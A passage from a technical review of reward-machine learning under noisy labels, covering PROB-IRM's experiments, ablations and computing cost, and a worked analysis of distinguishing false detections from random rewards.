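However, PROB-IRM ignores differences in reward that matter. In the Mining task, selling platinum earns slightly more on average than selling gold. If both sales count as successes, PROB-IRM can send both to $u_A$ with a reward of 1, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer platinum. PROB-IRM also cannot represent a reward that arrives halfway through a task.

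The method fails completely on a task that rewards the agent repeatedly until time runs out, because every trace is then incomplete. A machine with no edges explains all of these traces and has a length of zero, so no other machine can have a lower score. The agent would train on a reward of 0 at every step, whatever reward it received from the environment.

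## How well noise-tolerant learners perform

The main evidence on PROB-IRM comes from the 2026 article by Parac and colleagues, who compared it with two other agents besides ISA. One has a correct, handwritten machine and only needs to learn a policy. It tracks a belief over machine states, as PROB-IRM does, and the researchers intended it as an upper bound. The other has no machine and feeds its observations and the event probabilities into an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

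Parac and colleagues tested PROB-IRM on the three OfficeWorld tasks and three WaterWorld tasks where ISA had struggled. They set sensor confidence to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8 and usually made only one detector noisy. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps in Coffee and CoffeeMail, 1,000 in VisitABCD and 150 in WaterWorld. They chose the settings by random search on Coffee and used the same settings for every other task.

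### Results on the six tasks

| Task | PROB-IRM compared with the handwritten machine | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Same final performance, slower to get there | Never succeeds consistently |
| CoffeeMail | Comparable at every noise level | Fails |
| VisitABCD | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Fails at every noise level |
| RGB | Close at every noise level | Learns much more slowly |
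| RG-B | Same final performance and speed | Learns more slowly, but succeeds |
| RGBC | Succeeds at every noise level | Makes no progress |

PROB-IRM starts without a machine, so some delay is unavoidable. On Coffee the delay grew with the noise.

Parac and colleagues attribute the loss on VisitABCD at 0.8 to one particularly difficult seed. With only five runs, a single run that earned nothing would lower the average return to 0.8 even if the other four were perfect. Five runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often such failures happen. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate between about 1% and 72%, and even five successes would not rule out a failure rate of 45%.

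The article defines the return as the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode, excluding shaping rewards. It does not specify whether the curves show the environment's rewards or the ones PROB-IRM trains on, which are calculated from its own beliefs about the reward machine. Only the environment's rewards would allow a fair comparison with the recurrent network, which has no such beliefs.

The recurrent network had two disadvantages unrelated to its kind of memory. First, the agents with reward machines received shaping rewards for progress, which an agent without a machine cannot calculate. This probably doesn't explain the gap on Coffee, because PROB-IRM reached a similar level there without shaping, but it might on the longer tasks. Second, the LSTM was small. It had 32 units, the largest of the three sizes in the search, and a larger network might have done better.

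Still, other studies found similar results. Li and colleagues' memory-only agents made little progress. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) report that their own method, which learns the automaton and the detectors together, outperformed earlier approaches based on recurrent networks.

### Why a learned machine beat the correct one

PROB-IRM did better than the handwritten machine on Coffee when the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, so the handwritten machine was not an upper bound. Parac and colleagues attribute this to belief in $u_A$ building up more slowly, as described earlier, which meant that fewer episodes ended by mistake.

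Steps without a detection can hardly be responsible. At a confidence of 0.8, when the office detector does not fire, the probability that the agent is in the office is about 0.00002. Even if the agent were certain it had coffee, 500 such steps would raise its belief in success by only about one percentage point.

False detections are a bigger danger, because one false office detection after a coffee detection is enough to stop the episode. False office detections occur about once every 430 steps, so a trained agent that needs ten steps to get from the coffee to the office would lose about 2% of its episodes this way. An untrained agent may wander for hundreds of steps and lose many more. A false decoration detection could do similar damage, since it alone puts a belief of 0.8 in $u_R$, but Parac and colleagues discuss only $u_A$.

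Underestimating its success does the agent little harm, because the environment ends the episode after a real delivery whatever the agent believes. Suppose a different machine gave $u_A$ a belief of 0.45 after the office detection, instead of 0.64. A false detection would no longer stop the episode, and a real delivery would still succeed. The agent would train on a smaller reward, and the error that determines when to relearn would rise from 0.45 to 0.80 per delivery, but neither change need affect what the agent does.

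A high return is therefore weak evidence that PROB-IRM has recovered the true task. It may instead have found a machine that works well with these particular detectors, belief update and stopping rule. The learned machine might lose its advantage if the agent with the handwritten machine ignored its belief in the terminal states while the episode was still running.

A more direct test would run each learned machine on the true event labels and check whether its last state matches the outcome. Parac and colleagues report no such test, but they have released the learned machines and the raw data, so others could do it. If someone installed better detectors, the handwritten machine would remain correct, but a machine that compensates for the old detectors might not. Such a machine could also mislead anyone who reads it to find out what the task requires.

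### Longer tasks

Parac and colleagues tested PROB-IRM on longer tasks by varying the number of locations in VisitABCD at a confidence of 0.8. Agents did well with up to three locations, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. They attribute the decline to the exponential loss of error-free goal traces noted earlier.

The calculations in the table show how this could happen if every location's detector is noisy. They assume one square per location and a successful 300-step episode in which all the real visits are detected.

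| Locations | Chance of no false detections in 300 steps | Share of samples that keep every real visit | Final belief in success | Relearning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 6% | 41% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 0.33 | 1.12 |

The last three columns ignore false detections. The real decline would be steeper because longer tasks also take more steps.

Sampling alone would not prevent the learner from finding the right sequence. With five locations, a third of the samples from a cleanly detected success show that sequence, while each sequence missing one location makes up only 8%. False detections during long, aimless episodes obscure the right sequence more than sampling does.

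The relearning error also rises with each added location, and it already exceeds the threshold of 0.6 with three locations. PROB-IRM accepts only better-scoring machines, which should prevent most needless replacements, but every attempt still takes solving time.

The article does not specify whether all the location detectors were noisy in this experiment or only the first. If only the first was noisy, the chance of a 300-step trace without false detections would be about 50% for any number of locations, and the exponential explanation would be much weaker. The article also reports no run with perfect detectors for comparison. An untrained agent rarely visits five locations in the right order by chance, so part of the collapse may come from how hard it is to explore rather than from noise.

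### Trained detectors

The trained linear classifiers are a harder test than the simulated detectors because they often miss real events and report false ones, and they can also report events unrelated to the task.

On Coffee, PROB-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the handwritten machine, which itself fell short of the best possible performance. Most of the loss seems to come from acting on poor labels, since a correct machine did not prevent it. The learned machine also did not keep the advantage it had in the earlier experiment with three noisy detectors. Parac and colleagues ran this test only on Coffee, their easiest task, so it is unclear whether PROB-IRM could learn a four-step machine from classifiers like these.

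### Which parts of the method matter

Parac and colleagues also changed or removed parts of PROB-IRM one at a time:

| Change | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No class weights | Coffee | Slower and less stable learning |
| No traces generated from the current machine | RGBC at 0.8 | Much slower learning |
| Penalty budget of 100 or 200 instead of 3,200 | CoffeeMail | Machines that don't solve the task reliably |
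| Relearning threshold anywhere from 0 to 2 | CoffeeMail | Little difference |

Without class weights, the first machine PROB-IRM learned on Coffee encoded only that the agent should avoid decorations. A random agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee, so failures dominate the examples. The agent eventually recovered, because once it had learned to avoid decorations, its episodes lasted longer and became more informative.

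The generated traces help more on RGBC than the Coffee calculation in the previous section suggests. One reason may be that longer paths yield more traces per episode, which gives the current machine more influence on the examples.

The result for the relearning threshold is reassuring because a threshold of 0 makes PROB-IRM try to relearn at nearly every opportunity, while a threshold of 2 lets it keep a machine that typically gives the true outcome a probability of only 13.5%. Parac and colleagues credit this result to the comparison of scores, which blocks changes that do not improve the fit. CoffeeMail suits this test because PROB-IRM relearns several times on it, whereas on Coffee it needed to learn a machine only once.

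Larger penalty budgets gave better results on CoffeeMail but also more variable ones. Parac and colleagues settled on 3,200 because of ILASP's time limit of 60 minutes. (They call it the smallest budget for which ILASP consistently finishes in time. They presumably mean the largest, since a higher budget tends to make the search longer.)

Each of these tests used a single task, usually an easy one. A relearning threshold that hardly matters on CoffeeMail could matter on a five-location sequence, where even the correct machine exceeds the default threshold.

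### Computing cost

ILASP's share of the total running time depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Average at 1.0 | Average at 0.9 | Average at 0.8 | Highest at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| CoffeeMail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% | 75.42% |
| RGB | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% | 7.10% |
| RG-B | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% | 2.23% |
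| RGBC | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% | 30.66% |

When ILASP takes 75% of the time, the run lasts about four times as long as it would without the solver. Parac and colleagues attribute the increase to the set of examples growing during training and to the way ILASP searches. To guarantee the best-scoring machine, ILASP raises a limit on the score until it finds a solution. It has to raise the limit further when the data are noisy, because even the best machine leaves many examples unexplained.

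The paper concludes that ILASP's share of the computation generally rises with noise in both OfficeWorld and WaterWorld. RG-B is an exception, since ILASP's share was larger with perfect detectors than with noisy ones.

These figures are shares of running time, so they depend on how fast the environment is. A physical robot takes much longer per step than a simulated ball, so the same amount of solving would be a smaller share. The sharp rise on VisitABCD is more worrying for longer tasks, because the solver could reach its time limit before it finds a reward machine.

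### Changes since the 2024 version

The 2024 version of PROB-IRM used tabular Q-learning and could not handle continuous environments such as WaterWorld. It also relearned its machine more often as the noise increased, and shaping helped it more at high noise. In the 2026 experiments, noise had little effect on how often the machine was relearned or how much shaping helped. Parac and colleagues attribute both differences to collecting more traces before learning a machine, which gives ILASP a more representative sample.

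That explanation is plausible, but the noise levels also differ. The 2024 experiments included detectors whose detections were right only half the time, while the 2026 experiments went no lower than 80%. The new version may well be more stable, but it has not been tested under the earlier paper's hardest condition.

Another limitation is that PROB-IRM needs a fixed list of events in advance and a detector for each. The machine it learns can also leave out events that the agent can never skip, such as reaching the coffee when it is on the only route to the office. To prevent this, Parac and colleagues suggest adding negative examples, which are traces that the machine would accept but the environment cannot produce. An existing method generates these up to a chosen length, but the right length depends on the task.

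### The lack of independent tests

PROB-IRM's developers ran all of these experiments themselves, in small simulated worlds. Two of them, Furelos-Blanco and Russo, had also helped develop ISA, the main competitor, so the team had expert knowledge of it. However, they tested ISA with a training set-up that made it time out on RGBC even without noise.

No independent replication of PROB-IRM seems to have appeared yet. Other groups have had little time to test the version in the October 2026 journal article, though the 2024 version has been available for longer.

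Other groups have studied related problems with different methods, so their results cannot confirm PROB-IRM's. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, revise the event labels before inferring an exact machine. Dewidar and Umili train the detectors and the automaton as one system, which removes the need for ready-made detectors. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also needs no ready-made detectors, and uses a SAT solver to infer both the labelling function and the machine's transitions from sequences of environment states.

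The most useful next experiment would be to run PROB-IRM and the label-revising method of Verginis and colleagues on the same maps with the same detectors. Parac and colleagues describe that method as the most similar to theirs but did not include it in their comparison. OfficeWorld would suit both methods because the agent can return to the same squares and events stay in place during an episode.

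## Telling a false label from a random reward

A learner built for noisy labels and a learner built for random rewards can produce incompatible explanations of the same records. For example, on each of 100 trips, an agent's coffee detector fired once and the agent then entered the office. The agent earned a reward of 1 on 90 trips and 0 on the other ten. The office detector is perfect, the coffee detector almost never misses real coffee, and an episode continues until the agent succeeds or runs out of time.

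Perhaps every detection was right but 10% of the cups are weak, as in the weak-coffee task. Or perhaps every real cup earns 1 but 10% of the detections were false, so the agent reached the office without coffee. No paper on reward machines seems to work through this case, so the analysis below is derived from the published definitions.

Given the labels, weak cups and false detections both predict a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 on each trip. For any particular order of successes and failures, both therefore give the rewards a likelihood of

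$$0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-15}.$$

More trips of the same kind do not help tell the two explanations apart, because their likelihoods stay equal. If a share $f$ of detections is false and a share $b$ of real cups is weak, a trip succeeds with probability $(1-f)(1-b)$. Any mixture that makes this product 0.9 explains the data equally well, such as 5% false detections and 5.3% weak cups.

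This example leaves out a clue found in the original tasks, which is whether the episode ends when the agent reaches the office. Taking a weak cup there ends the episode in the weak-coffee task, but an agent that arrives without coffee in the ordinary Coffee task can continue.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Knowing the detector's accuracy helps most directly. If separate tests show that 99% of such detections are real, the probability of ten or more false ones in 100 trips is about 1 in 13 million. Most of the failures must then have another cause, and the best estimate for weak cups is 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 9%. If the tests show that only 90% are real, false detections can account for all ten failures. Up to about 8% of the cups could still be weak, however, because ten failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%.

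The share of real detections also rises as the agent visits coffee more often. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.998, the share is 90% for an agent that wanders evenly over OfficeWorld but 98% for one that reaches coffee on one step in ten. In the second case, false detections would cause about two failures per 100 trips, while weak cups would still cause ten. Comparing early and late failure rates can therefore help distinguish the two causes without new measurements of the detector.

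Another clue is where the detector fired. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, the true label of each square never changes. If the detector reports coffee at the same square on two trips and only one trip succeeds, a false detection cannot explain the difference, because the square had coffee on both trips or on neither.

Failures that cluster at one location suggest a false label. Suppose all ten failures followed a detection beside the potted plant and all 90 successes followed detections elsewhere. If every cup were equally likely to be weak, the chance of the ten failures falling on exactly those trips would be about 1 in 17 trillion. A broken machine that makes only weak coffee would produce the same pattern as the plant, but the agent should avoid the square in either case. The trips compared must come from the same map, since the same coordinates can hold different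 objects on different maps.

The agent can also read the square a second time before it leaves. If the 0.998 detector's errors are independent between readings, a second detection raises the probability of coffee from 0.9 to 0.9998, and a failure to detect coffee on the second reading lowers it to about 0.02. An agent that leaves only after two detections would almost never arrive without coffee, but 10% of its cups would still be weak. A second reading does not help with the potted plant if the camera makes the same mistake every time.

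If the agent offers the same cup twice, the second delivery fails whether the cup is weak or the agent has no cup. The second visit only shows whether the office draws a new reward each time. To distinguish a weak cup from a false detection, the agent has to return to the same square and fetch again. The new delivery succeeds with probability 0.9 if the square has coffee and never succeeds if it doesn't.

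### What to do after a failed delivery

The choice of explanation can change the agent's next action. In this example, the detector fired on a square that the agent had never used, and the delivery failed. The round trip from the office to that square takes ten steps, and the round trip to another coffee machine, which has supplied successful deliveries before, takes 30. Leaving the office and offering the same cup again takes two steps.

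With a discount factor of 0.99, fetching a new cup from the nearby square is worth 0.9 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 0.81, if the machine there is real and 10% of cups are weak. The other values follow in the same way, counting only the next delivery:

| Next action | If the cup was weak | If the detection was false | If each visit draws a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same cup again | 0 | 0 | **0.88** |
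| Return to the nearby square | **0.81** | 0 | 0.81 |
| Go to the distant machine | 0.67 | **0.74** | 0.67 |

Each explanation recommends a different action, although all three fit the 100 trips equally well.

An agent that considers a weak cup and a false detection equally likely should go to the distant machine if it has time for only one more trip. That trip is worth 0.70 on average, versus 0.41 for the nearby square. With time for two trips, it should try the nearby square first and go to the distant machine if that fails. This plan is worth 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the reverse order. The nearby attempt takes only ten steps, and a success proves that the square has coffee.

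### What each method assumes

Each of the main methods assumes part of the answer. In this table, "label revision" is the method from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, and "belief tracking" covers the methods Li and colleagues compared in 2024.

| Method | Event labels | Rewards | Outcomes | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRMI | Exact | Random within a known bound; noise must not hide a difference in means | Not used | Unknown, with deterministic moves |
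| Sampling version of L\* | Exact | Random, from a finite set of values | Not used | Unknown, possibly with random moves |
| PROB-IRM | A probability for each event, from independent detectors | 1 for success, −1 for a dead end, 0 otherwise | Always correct | Unknown, with deterministic moves |
| Label revision | Fixed on each square but unknown; estimates must eventually be more likely right than wrong | Exact and fixed by the true labels | Not used separately | Unknown, with deterministic moves |
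| Belief tracking | Uncertain; the most accurate method needs training episodes with the true machine states | Exact and visible during training | Follow from the true machine state | Known, with deterministic moves |

SRMI and the sampling version of L\* treat every detection as real, so they can only attribute the ten failures to chance in the task. In *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, which presents an early version of the L\* method, Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) explicitly attribute different rewards for the same labels to a random reward signal. Their observation table would record a 90% chance of success after "coffee, office" whether the cups were weak or the detections were false.

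That figure is a good prediction while the agent's behaviour stays the same. But if false detections caused the failures, it becomes too low once the agent visits real coffee machines more often. The learned reward machine also gives the agent no reason to prefer the distant coffee machine, since both squares produce the label "coffee". SRMI may also fail to learn to track coffee at all, because rewards of 0 and 1 can violate its assumption about noise.

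PROB-IRM makes the opposite mistake if the detector is reliable and the cups are weak. It can represent a successful delivery but not a delivery that succeeds nine times out of ten, so its best machine cannot explain the failures. A better detector increases the relearning error. If the agent's final belief in success is 0.99 on every trip, the average error is 0.47, which is below the threshold of 0.6. If the belief is 0.999, the error rises to 0.69, and PROB-IRM starts relearning a machine it cannot improve.

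The agent also never gets to try another cup, which could reveal why the delivery failed, because PROB-IRM stops an episode when the agent's belief in success reaches 0.5. A detection with 90% confidence followed by a certain office visit puts that belief at 0.9.

Label revision would correct the false detections if the detector's errors vary between readings. It would not resolve the contradictory rewards from weak cups, because those labels are already right.

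Li and colleagues define the history as observations and actions, without rewards, so a policy can use a failed delivery as evidence only if the failure appears in the agent's observations. Their POMDP formulation could include weak cups, since hidden states in a POMDP may change at random, but the methods they tested assume a deterministic reward machine.

### Handling both kinds of noise together

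No published method seems to infer a reward machine from both noisy labels and random rewards. In their review of related work, Parac and colleagues cite different papers on random transitions, random rewards and noisy labels, but name no method that handles them together.

Bourel and colleagues study a similar reward problem, since they allow random transitions and random rewards in the same reward machine, but their labels are exact and the agent sees the machine's state.

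If the machine and all the error rates are known, the published definitions suggest how to combine the two kinds of noise. The usual belief update needs a transition probability $\delta(u, L, u')$ in place of its yes-or-no condition, and a factor for how likely the observed reward $r$ is:

$$\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u') \propto \sum_{u \in U} \sum_{L \in 2^{\mathcal{P}}} \tilde{u}_t(u)\, P(L \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\, \delta(u, L, u')\, P(r \mid u, L, u').$$

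The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. With 5% false detections and 5% weak cups, an agent that has just failed would assign a 51% probability to having had no coffee and 49% to a weak cup. Repeated readings of the same square would still distort this update.

Learning the machine is harder, and simply joining two existing methods would not work. One could, for instance, sample grounded traces as PROB-IRM does and count their rewards in an L\* table. Assume that false detections caused all ten failures and that the learner correctly gives each detection a probability of 0.9. It would keep "coffee" in 90% of its samples, whatever the reward. With one sample per trip, the expected counts are:

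| Sampled events | Reward of 1 | Reward of 0 | Apparent chance of success | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 81 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| Office only | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0% |

On these trips, coffee would appear to make no difference. The sampling does not take into account whether the delivery succeeded, which is the most useful evidence about the detection. Office visits with no detection would correct the second row somewhat, but the first would stay at 90%.

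A learner could instead weight each possible trace by how well it explains the reward. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method, does this by alternating between estimating the hidden events and re-estimating the model. Suppose the learner is given that 10% of detections are false and that an agent without coffee earns nothing. Its initial estimate is that 10% of real cups are weak. It attributes about 5.3 of the ten failures to false detections and 4.7 to weak cups, lowering its estimate of weak cups to 5%. Further rounds give 3.3%, 2.5% and so on towards zero, the correct answer in this case.

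This works only because the learner is given the false-detection rate. If it had to estimate that rate from the same 100 trips, it could settle on any combination of false detections and weak cups that predicts 90% success, depending on its initial estimates.
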